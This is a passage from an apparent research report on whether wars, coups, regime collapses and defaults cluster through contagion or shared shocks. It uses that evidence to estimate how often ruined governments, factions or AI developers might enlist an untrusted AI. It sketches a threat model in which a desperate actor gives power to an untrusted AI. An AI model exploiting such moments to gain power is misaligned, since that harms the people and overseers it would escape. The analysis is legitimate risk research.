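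In *Contagion or Confusion?* (2008), Buhaug and Gleditsch tried to separate contagion from shared causes of civil war. Poor countries have more civil wars and tend to have poor neighbours, so civil wars would cluster even if none spread across a border. In 6,591 country-years from 1950 to 2001, a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths was nearly twice as likely to break out if at least one bordering country already had a civil conflict.

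Controlling for each country's own income, population and political institutions reduced the estimated effect of a neighbouring conflict by about 30%, but it remained statistically significant. With these controls, the odds of an outbreak were about 47% higher when a neighbour was in conflict. The effect also remained in a test that compares each country only with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference between countries. A shock that hits several neighbours in the same years could still account for some of it.

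Two more findings support real contagion. Countries with ethnic ties to the people fighting next door were at greater risk than other neighbours, though this result was only borderline significant. A separatist war next door also carried roughly twice the risk of a war over control of the government, and the added risk was of another separatist war. Both findings fit the idea that a revolt inspires or arms related groups across the border.

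Researchers disagree about whether civil war is contagious. Hegre and colleagues concluded in 2001 that income and type of government fully explained the clustering. Buhaug and Gleditsch reply that this study counted only major civil wars and so left out contagion to and from smaller ones. Black (2012), in *The Spread of Violent Civil Conflict*, argues that spread from one state to another is rare, depends on what states do, and is preventable. Spread can be rare even if a war next door raises the risk by half, because outbreaks are so uncommon in any given year that a risk half again as high is still low.

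The ruin rate depends on which wars spread. A government usually risks losing a province in a separatist revolt, but it risks losing power in a war over central government. Buhaug and Gleditsch found that wars over central government were generally not contagious. Contagion among civil wars therefore probably creates fewer ruined governments than the overall effect suggests. It may create more ruined rebel factions, which could also enlist untrusted AI.

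### One war, many ruined states

Ruin can be heavily clustered even if wars start independently, because a war can involve two states or twenty. Suppose that wars start independently, one every 1.91 years on average, and that 95% of them involve two states and 5% involve twenty (these proportions are invented). On average, about 1.5 states then enter a war each year. If states entered separately and independently, the variance of the yearly number would equal its mean. In this example the variance is about eight times the mean, even though the starts of wars follow a Poisson process.

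If each state that enters a war had a 10% chance of becoming ruined and enlisting untrusted AI, at least one would do so in about 11% of years. If the same number of states entered wars independently, the figure would be about 14%. Bunching lowers the figure for the same reason as in the 20-actor example.

Whether wars appear to start in clusters therefore depends largely on what researchers count. Cirillo and Taleb merged related conflicts into one event. Davis, Duncan and Siverson (1978), in *The Dynamics of Warfare*, split wars such as the Second World War into pairs of states to separate contagion from differences in how prone states are to war.

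Okamoto and colleagues' model assumes that conflicts between one pair of countries are independent of those between any other pair. They say this assumption clearly failed in both world wars, when many countries entered almost simultaneously because of the side they had taken. Many pairs then went from the end of the First World War to the start of the Second without a conflict, which left a surplus of gaps between conflicts of about that length. The power law failed for 1900–1946 (*p* = 0.03) but was plausible for 1900–1938 (*p* = 0.45). Outside the world wars, their results are consistent with independence between pairs.

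Wars also vary widely in severity, with battle deaths in Clauset's data ranging from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. He estimates a 43% chance of at least one war that deadly in a century if wars continue to start and vary in size as they have since 1823. This implies a 5 or 6% chance in an exposure window of ten years. The estimate doesn't account for wars with new causes, such as a preventive war over AI, or for any lasting effect of nuclear deterrence.

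### How much a hundred wars can show

Failing to reject a Poisson process does not show that wars start independently, and a test based on 95 wars can miss substantial clustering. Suppose a shock triples the rate of new wars in one year out of ten, while the long-run average stays the same. The variance of the yearly counts would then be about 13% above their mean. Over 181 years, the ratio of variance to mean typically varies by about 10% through chance alone, so a standard test of the yearly counts would miss the shocks more than half the time.

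A test of yearly war counts would almost certainly detect much stronger shocks, such as those in the 20-actor example, where the ruin rate is 16 times higher in a shock year than in a calm one. If the rate of new wars varied in the same way, the variance of the yearly counts would be about 2.7 times the mean.

Clauset acknowledges the problem and gives an example. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years. Even if that slower pace continued, it would take about another hundred years to distinguish it from chance. He considers adding civil wars, which are about three times as common, but rejects this because they have different causes. Cirillo and Taleb's data include more conflicts, but few that could ruin many actors at once. Those with at least five million deaths are 93 years apart on average.

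The record makes very strong clustering of war starts unlikely, at least over several years, but does not rule out moderate clustering. The rare war that draws in many states deserves more attention in a forecast of ruined actors than a small departure from Poisson timing.

### The count for 2025

In *Conflict trends*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Rustad (2026) counts 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, six more than in any earlier year since the data begin in 1946. The data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program at Uppsala University. *UCDP* (2026) classifies 13 of the 65 as wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year, the most since 1992. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025.

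The number of active conflicts depends on both how often they start and how long they last, so a high total does not by itself show that they start in clusters. With four independent starts a year, about 20 conflicts will be active at any time if they last five years on average, and about 60 if they last fifteen.

The jump in conflicts between states is harder to dismiss as chance. If the yearly number varied randomly around an average of two, it would reach eight about once in 900 years, compared with about once in 20 years for an average of four. The jump is therefore evidence against a constant low rate, but a lasting rise in the rate would explain it just as well as a temporary cluster would.

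The links between the conflicts are better evidence of clustering. PRIO connects several of the conflicts between states to one regional conflict involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States. The German broadcaster DW notes that Israel was fighting in Gaza, Syria, Lebanon and Iran and against the Houthis in Yemen. These conflicts clearly did not arise independently, but a government fighting in five conflicts counts as only one actor that could be ruined.

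Rustad finds that the 65 conflicts took place in 35 countries, and even 35 probably overstates how many governments were in danger of ruin. A conflict is counted once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year, which few governments would see as a threat to their survival.

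## Statistics of coups and revolutions: contagion or shared causes?

Coups come in waves, but the most thorough statistical work finds little sign that a coup in one country makes a coup elsewhere more likely. Protests probably do spread across borders. Government collapses matter more for the ruin rate, however, and they seem to depend more on shared shocks such as recessions than on events in neighboring countries.

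A coup threatens a ruler much more directly than most of the conflicts in PRIO's count. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Coups are still an imperfect proxy for ruin, because rulers have time to enlist an untrusted AI only if they see a coup coming, or survive one and fear the next.

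### An early finding of contagion

Li and Thompson (1975) studied coups from 1946 to 1970. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou describe this as the first systematic test of coup contagion with a global sample (*Are coups really contagious?*, Good Authority, 2021). Li and Thompson fitted a Poisson process and a *contagious Poisson* model, in which each coup raises the rate of further coups. They concluded that earlier coups raised the odds of later ones.

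This method is limited because contagion and shared causes can produce identical counts. In a simple contagious Poisson model, the rate starts each year at *a* and rises by *b* with every coup, so after *k* coups it is *a* + *bk*. If *a* is 5.5 and *b* is 0.69, the yearly count has a mean of about eight coups and a variance of about 16, twice that of a Poisson process with the same mean.

Suppose instead that coups never influence one another, but some years are more dangerous than others. If the yearly rate has an average of eight and a standard deviation of about 2.8, and follows a common bell-like curve called the gamma distribution, the yearly counts have exactly the same distribution as under contagion. We therefore couldn't tell from yearly counts alone which model was right, however many years of data we had.

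Poor data could also make coups look contagious. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier datasets, and nearly two-thirds did not meet their definition. The alleged coups included 153 cases of insurgent fighting and 43 popular protests. If protests spread and a dataset records some of them as coups, coups will seem to spread too.

### Extreme bounds analysis

Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018) argue in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* that past methods could not separate clustering, common shocks and actual diffusion. Their own study used spatial models, which estimate whether an event in one country predicts similar events in linked countries, after allowing for other causes. Anyone building such a model has to decide which countries count as linked, how long the influence takes and which other causes to include. Each choice is debatable, and a researcher may unintentionally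 settle on the combination that gives a striking result.

*Extreme bounds analysis* deals with this by running the model with many combinations of these choices and checking whether the result holds. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, used it to test 66 possible causes of coups in 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Every model included seven standard factors, such as economic growth and the time since the last coup. To test each other factor, they added it to those seven, along with every set of up to three of the remaining 58. This produced about 32,600 models per factor. A second version, which compared each country only with itself, brought the total to more than three million.

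Under the original rule, a factor passed only if its lowest estimated effect minus two standard deviations had the same sign as its highest plus two standard deviations. So one odd model among thousands could disqualify a factor. Gassebner and colleagues used a milder rule, which requires more than 90% of the distribution of estimates to lie on one side of zero.

Miller and colleagues applied the method to contagion, varying its timing, the other causes in the model and the links between countries, including trade and geography. Miller writes in *Research Interests*, a page about his work, that the results of nearly 1.2 million models "clearly undercut coup contagion". Events that depend on large crowds, such as protests, did spread robustly. Miller and colleagues think this difference makes sense because the mechanisms that help mass movements spread are unlikely to work for violence by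 a small elite.

This result is much stronger evidence than a null result from a single regression, but it doesn't prove that coups never spread. Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail the test and still matter. Some of the other causes in a model may also be part of how coups spread. If a coup abroad sets off strikes at home and the strikes lead to a coup, controlling for strikes will hide some of the foreign coup's influence.

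In Gassebner and colleagues' test, the robust predictors of coups were slow growth, earlier coups in the same country, strikes, purges and government crises. Income and democracy, which many earlier studies included, were not robust predictors, nor were the characteristics of the army. Slow growth can easily affect a whole region at once, so it could produce a cluster of coups without contagion.

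Another robust result is that countries surrounded by democracies were less likely to have a coup, possibly because democratic neighbours refuse to cooperate with new juntas. This suggests an indirect form of contagion, in which a coup that replaces a democracy with a junta leaves neighbouring countries less protected against coups.

Regional studies disagree even about whether a coup makes coups in neighbouring countries more or less likely. Good Authority describes research on Africa in which a recent coup raised the risk, and research on 106 years of Latin American history in which it lowered the risk.

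### The African coups since 2020

Africa had very few coups between 2015 and 2018. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* lists two failed attempts, in Burundi and Burkina Faso, and the successful coup against Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. In 2021, there were as many attempts as in the previous six years combined, and four succeeded.

*The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022, *Journal of Democracy*) considers a twelve-month period with six successful coups and three failed ones. Singh sees no evidence of a contagious wave. He thinks several countries already prone to coups happened to have them at about the same time.

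A year with nine or more coups could plausibly be a coincidence. Powell and Thyne's data contain about 35 coups worldwide in the decade to 2010, or about 3.5 a year. At that rate, the chance of nine or more in a given year is only 1%, but the chance of at least one such year in 20 is about 18%. It is higher still if the twelve months can start at any time, since an observer can then pick out the worst stretch. However, coups continued in Niger and Gabon in 2023, which fits a lasting rise in the rate better than one unlucky year.

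Singh does identify a possible cause of such a rise, finding that the norms against coups that developed after the Cold War have weakened. He doesn't expect coups to become as common as they were before those norms developed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute traces part of the weakening to the African Union, which had consistently suspended governments that came to power through coups. It did not immediately suspend Zimbabwe after its 2017 coup, Sudan after its 2019 coup, or Chad after an unconstitutional transfer of power in 2021.

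A weakening norm is hard to classify as either a common shock or contagion. It raises the risk in many countries at once, like a common shock. But if plotters became bolder because earlier plotters had gone unpunished, each unpunished coup made the next one more likely, which is contagion. A model that tests for extra risk among neighbours or trade partners would probably fail to detect this contagion because the risk rises everywhere.

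Powell and Ben Hammou raised a related problem a year before Singh's article. Researchers usually test for imitation within three years or less, but plotters may wait to see how a coup turns out. The Egyptian officers who took power in 1952 became a model only after Gamal Abdel Nasser had become a regional hero. Officers probably inspired by them seized power in Iraq six years after the Egyptian coup, in Yemen after ten years and in Libya after 17. A three-year test would count none of these as contagion. Even so, Powell and Ben Hammou doubted that the plotters of 2021 were learning tactics from one another, and thought it more likely that they had learned that the international reaction would be mild.

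Slow imitation is difficult to test. Over 17 years, almost any coup will have an earlier coup that could have inspired it, so the evidence has to come from what the plotters said and did. Slow imitation also matters less for clustering, because copies six, ten and 17 years later do not produce a wave.

Contagion may also be real but hidden by the reactions of other rulers. On the day of the Gabon coup, Rwanda's president accepted the retirement of twelve generals, and the next day Cameroon's president announced a major reshuffle of defence officials. Using data from 1976 to 2005, Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster found in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer Group Effects* that rulers copied one another's use of counterbalancing, which means setting up rival forces so that no single group can seize power. These rulers learned mainly from countries with a similar history of coups.

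If a foreign coup encourages plotters and also puts rulers on guard, the two effects can cancel out in the statistics. Only the net effect matters for the ruin rate, and it appears to be small. It could grow if rulers became worse at protecting themselves or if AI made coups easier.

#### The count after 2023

The Foreign Policy Research Institute counted ten successful coups in Africa from 2019 to 2023. It also counted 214 attempts since 1960, of which at least 106 succeeded. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau that November, bringing the number of successful coups since 2019 to at least twelve. Soldiers in Benin attempted a coup in December 2025 but failed.

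Guinea-Bissau shows how uncertain such a count can be. According to Africanews' *Bissau : les élections présidentielle et législatives fixées à novembre 2028* (2026), the army seized power just before officials were to publish provisional election results and has since postponed new elections until November 2028. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that opponents and observers suspect the ousted president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, of arranging the coup himself to avoid losing the election. He has always denied it. A staged coup would probably not meet Powell and Thyne's definition, because nobody would have been trying to unseat him against his will.

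If the suspicion is correct, this was a gamble by a leader who expected ruin, and it went badly for him. The new rulers removed his allies from their posts and kept him from returning to the country.

Niger's junta survived a revolt on 29 August 2026. allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* calls it a mutiny and reports fighting near the airport, the presidential palace and the state television station. The junta regained control only with the support of Russia's Africa Corps. The revolt counts as a coup attempt only if the soldiers meant to remove the country's leader, rather than just protest how he was running the war.

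In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, Ben Hammou describes a feedback loop in Niger, where officers took power in 2023 promising to defeat jihadist insurgents, the insurgency got worse, and the junior soldiers who bore the losses became angry with the junta. He sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso. The insurgency is a shared cause that could bring down any of the three juntas, even if a coup in one country had no influence on plotters in another.

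### Revolts and the fall of regimes

The evidence that revolts spread is stronger. Protesters can see that a crowd in another country has brought down a regime like their own, and copy the crowd's methods. Researchers who study waves of democratization have often assumed that the fall of dictatorships spreads the same way. Gleditsch and Ward (2006) argue in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* that forces outside a country often help bring democracy about, partly by changing the relative power of groups within it.

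*Diffusion or Confusion?* (Houle, Kayser and Xiang, 2016) disputes how much of a democratic wave diffusion can explain. An earlier version, *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves* (2014), points out that most studies had tested whether autocracies with democratic neighbours were more likely to democratize, regardless of when those neighbours had democratized. By that measure, Mexico's transition in 2000 counts as evidence of diffusion because Mexico borders the United States. But the United States had been democratic for two centuries, so bordering it cannot explain why Mexico's transition came in 2000 and not in another year.

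Houle and colleagues therefore separated the breakdown of a dictatorship from the choice of what replaces it. Their data cover 125 autocracies from 1875 to 2004. About 7.8% of autocracies broke down in a given year, and nearly a quarter of those became democracies. They fitted a pair of linked equations, one for each step, to account for fallen regimes not being a random sample of all regimes.

Recent democratization among neighbours predicted whether a democracy would replace a fallen dictatorship, but not whether the dictatorship would fall. If half of a country's neighbours had democratized in the past year, a dictatorship that fell had about a 50% chance of giving way to a democracy. Slow growth did predict whether a dictatorship would fall.

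This two-step result may explain why Miller and colleagues found that democratic transitions spread. A transition requires both steps, so transitions can spread even if breakdowns do not. Only the breakdown matters for the ruin rate, because the dictator loses power whether a democracy or another dictatorship follows.

The economic shocks are certainly clustered. Houle and colleagues define a growth crisis as average growth below −2% over three years. An autocracy had an 8% chance of being in one if none of its neighbours was, 41% if some were and 68% if all were. Droughts showed a similar pattern.

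These shocks may not be large enough to explain the waves. In the main model, a severe contraction goes with a breakdown risk of about 10% a year, not far above the average of 7.8%. If all 20 autocracies in a region had a severe contraction in the same year, we would expect about two breakdowns instead of the 1.6 expected in an average year, and that difference is too small to make a wave.

Houle and colleagues estimate a much larger effect when they use rainfall to isolate changes in growth that politics did not cause. This approach works only if drought affects regimes through growth alone, but drought could also bring down a government in other ways, such as by driving hungry people into the cities. The evidence that bad economies topple dictators is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

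The theory can explain at most part of the wave of democratization in Latin America. Many countries there had borrowed heavily, and when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1979, they could no longer afford to refinance their debts. Twelve transitions to democracy followed between 1979 and 1986. But four of them came in 1979 and 1980, before the debt crisis began in Mexico in 1982, so the crisis may have continued the wave but can't have started it.

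A weakness of the neighbour measure is that it covers only countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles by water. *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion* (Goldring and Greitens, 2019) finds that dictatorships often break down along networks of similar regimes instead. People in a one-party state may follow events in a distant one-party state more closely than those in a neighbouring monarchy, and a test based on distance would miss this.

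#### Shocks from the great powers

Political shocks can be larger than economic ones. In *From Shocks to Waves*, Gunitsky (2014) studies "hegemonic shocks", abrupt shifts in the distribution of power among leading states. He finds that they shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism, even after allowing for domestic conditions and diffusion between countries.

He describes three ways this happens. A rising power can impose its type of regime by force or attract other countries through trade and patronage. Its success also shows foreigners how well its system works, so some imitate it. Although imitation spreads from one country to others, here the shock starts it, and the countries that copy the winner may not be copying one another.

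Houle and colleagues argue that the 1989 collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, which looks like a textbook case of contagion, mainly resulted from Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to give up the threat of Soviet invasion. Once that threat had gone, all of these governments were in danger, whichever fell first.

Some of the governments that come to power after a great-power shock may soon face ruin themselves. Gunitsky argues in a working paper that waves of diffusion inevitably end in partial or total rollback.

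#### Protests that fail

Researchers disagree even about whether protests spread. Houle and Kayser (2019), in *The Two-step Model of Clustered Democratization*, cite work by Brancati and Lucardi that found no support for the diffusion of pro-democracy protests, contrary to Miller and colleagues' result for mass events. The studies may disagree partly because they count different events, since pro-democracy protests are only one kind of unrest.

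If protests do spread, they may create more ruined actors than fallen governments. The revolts in Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 inspired protests across the Middle East and North Africa, but most governments there survived. A ruler who watches a similar regime fall may expect to be next, and that could lead him to accept help from an untrusted AI even if the protests would have failed anyway.

### What to expect after a wave

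Contagion and a shared cause lead to different forecasts once the shared cause has gone. In the 20-actor example, the ruin rate is 32% in a shock year and 2% in a calm one. Suppose a shock has just ended, leaving six actors ruined. If the crises had only a shared cause, the expected number of ruined actors in the next year is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. With an enlistment rate of 10%, the chance of at least one enlistment is 3.9%.

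If each crisis also triggers an average of 0.5 others in the following year, the expected number is 0.4 + 6 × 0.5 = 3.4. The chance of at least one enlistment is then about 29%, more than seven times as high.

The difference disappears if nobody knows whether the shock is over. If a shared cause has a 50% chance of lasting another year, the expected number of crises is 0.5 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 3.4, the same as under contagion. A forecaster who saw only the number of crises could not tell which process had produced them, and would have to find out whether the cause, such as a debt crisis or an insurgency, had ended.

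For coups, the evidence favours a forecast based mostly on shared causes. A coup in a neighbouring country is a weaker reason to raise the estimate of a government's ruin rate than a regional recession or a spreading insurgency. The causes of the recent African coups have lasted for years, so the ruin rate there may stay high for a long time even without contagion.

A coup does justify assuming a higher rate of ruin in the country where it happened, because past coups are among the few robust predictors of new ones. Burkina Faso, for example, had two in 2022. Officers who take power in a coup are therefore more likely than most rulers to become ruined actors themselves.

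## Statistics of company defaults and financial crises

Companies default in clusters, and visible conditions such as falling share prices explain most of the clustering, but probably not all of it. Models that allowed only for those conditions badly underestimated how many firms could fail together, though not the chance that at least one would fail.

Company defaults are the best data on clustered ruin because there are hundreds of them, with exact dates and monthly information about each firm beforehand. But they are only a proxy for the ruin rate. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) covers 496 US defaults, of which 176 began as bankruptcies. The rest were milder events, such as missed interest payments, though many of those firms later went bankrupt. Another 1,047 firms left the data through mergers or acquisitions, some of which may have rescued firms close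 to ruin.

### A clock that runs faster in bad times

*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) lists three reasons why defaults might cluster. The first is a common shock that affects many firms. The second is contagion, in which one firm's failure causes others to fail, as the collapse of the Penn Central railway did in 1970. The third is that a default can reveal something about other firms. When Enron and WorldCom failed, for example, investors learned of accounting irregularities that other companies might have been hiding too.

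Banks' standard models allowed mainly for common shocks. They relied on the *doubly stochastic* assumption, under which defaults are independent once we know the conditions that determine each firm's risk. Chance affects both how conditions develop and which firms default under them. The 20-actor example satisfies this assumption, because the actors' crises are independent once we know whether a year is a shock year.

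To test it, Das and colleagues needed each firm's *default intensity*, the rate at which a firm in its situation defaults. They used estimates for 2,770 US firms outside finance, which had 495 defaults between January 1979 and October 2004. The intensity of firm *i* at time *t* is

*λ*ᵢ(*t*) = exp(*β*₀ + *β*₁*D*ᵢ(*t*) + *β*₂*R*ᵢ(*t*) + *γ*₁*B*(*t*) + *γ*₂*S*(*t*))

*D* is the firm's "distance to default", or how far its assets exceed its debts, measured in standard deviations of annual asset growth. *R* is the firm's stock return over the past year, *B* is the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, and *S* is the past year's return on the S&P 500 share index. The *β*s and *γ*s are constants estimated from the data. Distance to default matters most. In Duffie and colleagues' later version of the model, a drop of one standard deviation in it multiplies a firm's intensity by about 3.3.

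Das and colleagues then measured time in expected defaults instead of years. They added up all the firms' intensities to get the expected number of defaults, and counted one unit of time whenever that number grew by one. A calm year might therefore last five units and a recession year 50. If the intensities are right and the doubly stochastic assumption holds, defaults should follow a Poisson process with a constant rate of one per unit, however much conditions change from year to year. A stretch of eight units, for example, should contain eight defaults on average, with a variance of eight.

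The 58 stretches of eight units in the data contained 8.3 defaults on average, with a variance of 14.9. For stretches of ten units the variance was 20.1, about twice what a Poisson process would give. Das and colleagues tested five lengths and rejected the Poisson process for all of them, with *p*-values of 0.0008 or less. For every length except the shortest, stretches with many defaults also tended to follow one another, as they would if the model left out a cause of default that changes slowly.

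Even so, the visible conditions explained most of the clustering. One test measures how many of the gaps between defaults are unusually short. Its result was 11.5 standard deviations from the value for a Poisson process on the ordinary calendar, but only 3.5 on the new clock.

Das and colleagues also estimated how much correlation the model lacked. They used a *Gaussian copula*, which assigns each firm a random score from a bell curve and counts the firm as defaulting if its score falls beyond a threshold. Correlating the firms' scores makes them default together more often. An extra correlation of 1% to 4% was enough to match the unexplained clustering. For comparison, they cite an estimate by Akhavein and colleagues of about 14% between firms in different sectors and 20% within a sector. That estimate did not first remove the effect of visible conditions.

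### Clustering or a poor model?

The test can fail either because defaults are not independent given the conditions or because the intensities are wrong, for instance because the model omits an observable condition. It cannot distinguish between these causes. Das and colleagues found that defaults exceeded the model's predictions when industrial production was growing slowly. They added industrial production to the model and repeated the tests, but still found too much clustering.

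Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, got a different answer from similar data by changing two details. First, they accounted for the day of the month. More than half of all defaults fell around the 1st and the 15th, probably because most bonds pay interest on those dates and firms default by missing a payment. If a model spreads the risk of default evenly over the month, this pattern looks like clustering. Second, they estimated each month's intensities using only information available at the time, from the previous five years. With both changes, most of the tests no longer rejected the doubly stochastic assumption. They add that Lando and Nielsen reached a similar result in 2009 by including more economic variables.

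Payment dates alone are unlikely to explain the excess in the longer stretches, since those with ten units lasted nearly seven months on average. Re-estimating the model may have mattered more. If defaults have been unexpectedly common for a few years, a model fitted to those years will predict more of them, whatever the cause. The model can therefore partly account for a slow-moving hidden factor without identifying it. If so, both studies may be right, since a hidden factor may exist and a forecaster who keeps updating the model may still be able to follow it fairly well.

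### Frailty

Statisticians use the term *frailty* for an unobserved factor that affects many members of a group. Duffie and colleagues give an example from the US mortgage crisis. Most models of mortgage losses left out how honestly borrowers and brokers had documented the borrowers' finances. When the documentation was worse than lenders had assumed, it was worse across a whole pool of loans at once.

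Duffie and colleagues added a hidden factor of this kind to the model of company defaults. It multiplies every firm's default intensity by the same amount, drifts randomly and tends to return to its average, with half of any disturbance gone after about three years. Nobody can observe the factor, so they inferred it from the defaults. Their estimate of it rises when more firms default than visible conditions predict, and falls when fewer do. They estimated that it made defaults about three times as frequent in 2001 as in 1995.

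To see how much this matters, they used three models to compute how many of the 1,813 firms active in January 1998 might default within five years. Each firm's individual risk is the same in all three models, but the models differ in how much of the hidden factor the firms share.

| Hidden factor | Defaults at the 95th percentile | Defaults at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 216 | 265 |
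| Same level in 1998, separate changes afterwards | 180 | 204 |
| Separate for each firm | 144 | 150 |

In fact, 195 of the firms defaulted. The chance of at least that many defaults was about one in ten with a fully shared factor and practically zero with separate factors.

Duffie and colleagues conclude that conventional estimates of extreme losses on typical portfolios are too low by "a full order of magnitude". The probability of a very bad outcome changes far more than its size does, so this factor is not a general multiplier for the number of failures. In the example, 265 defaults is less than twice 150.

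The hidden factor mainly changed the forecast for the group as a whole and didn't make the model much better at predicting which firms would default. In 1990 and 2001, the number of defaults was above the 99.9th percentile of the forecast without the hidden factor. In 1994, it was below the 1st percentile. A model that leaves out a shared factor therefore makes both unusually bad and unusually good years look too unlikely.

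The chance of at least one failure depends mainly on the good years. If each firm's own risk is estimated correctly, a model that ignores a shared factor overstates that chance, for the same reason that the independence baseline does in the 20-actor example. For a large group, the error is too small to notice. Among 1,813 firms, at least one default in five years was practically certain under all three models.

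As with first-to-default contracts, a shared risk benefits whoever bears the first losses on investments backed by pools of loans. Some investors buy "first-loss" slices, which absorb the earliest losses, and others buy senior slices, which lose money only after many borrowers have defaulted. Duffie and colleagues argue that allowing for the hidden problem with mortgage documents would have raised the price of the first-loss slices and lowered the price or credit rating of the senior ones.

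We keep the average ruin rate at 5% and the enlistment rate at 10%. If the 20 actors share a hidden factor that varies over the long run as much as Duffie and colleagues' estimates imply, the chance of at least one enlistment falls from 9.5% to 9.3% a year, and the chance of two or more rises from 0.45% to 0.64%.

### Does one default cause another?

A model with only shared factors leaves out contagion, in which one firm's default directly harms the health of other firms. In *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018) rejected the hypothesis that shared factors alone, visible and hidden, explain the clustering of US company defaults. They found strong evidence of contagion, and once their model included it, the remaining clustering was statistically insignificant.

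Frailty and contagion are easy to confuse because the estimated risk of other firms rises after a default in both cases. With frailty, the estimate rises only because forecasters learn from a surprising default that conditions were worse than they looked. With contagion, the default itself harms the other firms. Duffie and colleagues mention how the 2005 bankruptcy of Delphi, a maker of car parts, influenced General Motors' survival prospects.

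News of one firm's default can cause another firm to fail, even if the two never did business together. Schwenkler writes in *Exploring the sources of loan default clustering using survival analysis with frailty*, a set of discussion slides, that frailty began mostly as a "statistical artifact", a name for whatever the observable factors left unexplained. Researchers now understand it partly as the effect of investors who see one firm in trouble, suspect similar firms and become less willing to finance them.

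The share of clustering caused by contagion is therefore less certain than the clustering itself. If a model's hidden factor covers the whole economy, a hidden problem in one industry could also look like contagion. According to Kramer and Löffler, telecommunications companies made up 31% of defaulting issuers in the records of the rating agency Moody's in 2002. The industry had high debts and too much capacity, so many of these companies might have failed even if none had harmed another.

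A long-run default rate already includes the firms that defaulted because of contagion. An analyst who bases a ruin rate on it and then adds an allowance for contagion counts those firms twice. Contagion should instead raise the forecast after a first failure, when the survivors' ruin rate is higher than the long-run average.

### Governments that default together

Governments also default in clusters. The economist Anurag Singh (2018) describes several countries defaulting within a relatively short time as a recurring pattern in the historical data. The Latin American debt crisis, which began in Mexico in 1982, is a well-known case.

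Far fewer governments than companies default, so researchers often study market prices instead. A *credit default swap* is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its price rises when traders consider default more likely. Aït-Sahalia, Laeven and Pelizzon (2014), in *Mutual Excitation in Eurozone Sovereign CDS*, modelled these prices for countries that use the euro. Their model works like a Hawkes process with several types of event, in that a sudden jump in one country's default risk raises the rate of further jumps in that country and in others. They chose this form because high default probabilities clustered over days and across countries.

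Prices can exaggerate contagion, however. Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Helwege (2010) showed in a study of company bonds, *Is Credit Event Risk Priced?*, that investors who are unsure of their beliefs may demand substantial compensation for contagion, even if one default does little to cause another. In the euro crisis, investors doubted several governments that never defaulted. Ireland and Portugal received rescue loans and paid their bondholders, although Greece imposed losses on its private bondholders in 2012.

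Fear of a default may affect the ruin rate more than the default itself, because a government whose borrowing costs double in a month may expect to lose power even if a rescue comes later. A default can also be harmless to those in charge. Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, refused to pay some of his country's foreign bonds in 2008 and stayed in office until 2017. Counting defaults would therefore miss some ruined governments and include others that were never in danger.

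### From thousands of firms to a few actors

The results for large groups of firms apply poorly to a few AI developers or states, because each member's luck matters much more in a small group. Suppose a hidden factor doubles every firm's yearly risk of default from 2% to 4%. Among 1,813 firms, the expected number of defaults rises from 36 to 73, which is far enough outside normal variation to be obvious within a year. Among five firms, the chance of no defaults in a year falls from 90% to 82%. No defaults is still the most likely result, and a forecaster could wait decades without learning that the risk had doubled.

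Even with 25 years of data on nearly 2,800 firms, Duffie and colleagues found it hard to estimate how quickly the hidden factor returns to its average. They did not try to estimate separate hidden factors for each industry, because defaults were too rare. They also could not measure how much firms differ in ways the data do not show. There are only a few AI developers, so any such estimate for them would have to come from reasoning about their shared investors, suppliers and customers.

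Forecasters also have much worse information about the ruin of governments than about company defaults. The intensities that Das and colleagues used rank firms by default risk with an average accuracy of 88%, where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. Most of that accuracy comes from share prices and published accounts. Governments have no share price, and armies and rebel factions often hide how badly they are doing. More of the conditions these actors share would therefore stay hidden, and a model built on visible conditions would probably miss more of the clustering in their ruin than it misses in company defaults.

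This need not change the chance of at least one enlistment by much. If the ruin of the 20 actors were as correlated as the defaults of firms within one industry (about 20% on the copula scale), the chance would fall by at most half a percentage point from the baseline of 9.5%, according to the limit derived from Boutsikas and Koutras's theorem. The shock years in the original example make the covariance between two actors' crises about three times as large, so that example assumed stronger clustering than researchers have measured among ordinary firms.

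Crises could still be more correlated among actors that are larger and more closely connected than ordinary firms. But if the actors are rivals, one's crisis may make another's less likely, as it does for armies at war. When one AI developer collapses, for example, its customers and engineers may move to another. Data from thousands of firms mostly average over such rivalries, but in a group of five actors, a single rivalry can matter more than everything else they share.

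The period these studies cover may also have been unusually mild. *Intersectorial default contagion* cites a 2011 study by Giesecke and colleagues that found clusters of company defaults worse than those of the Great Depression. A ruin rate based on 1979 to 2004 leaves out such episodes, and the resulting error in the average could easily be larger than any error from assuming independence.

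## Historical cases in which one shock ruined many kinds of actor

Records of defaults or coups each cover one kind of crisis, but the worst shocks since 1914 spread from war to politics, or from finance to politics and war. Most of the governments they ruined surrendered, resigned or asked for help. A few gambled, and several of those gave power to people who wanted to overthrow or replace them.

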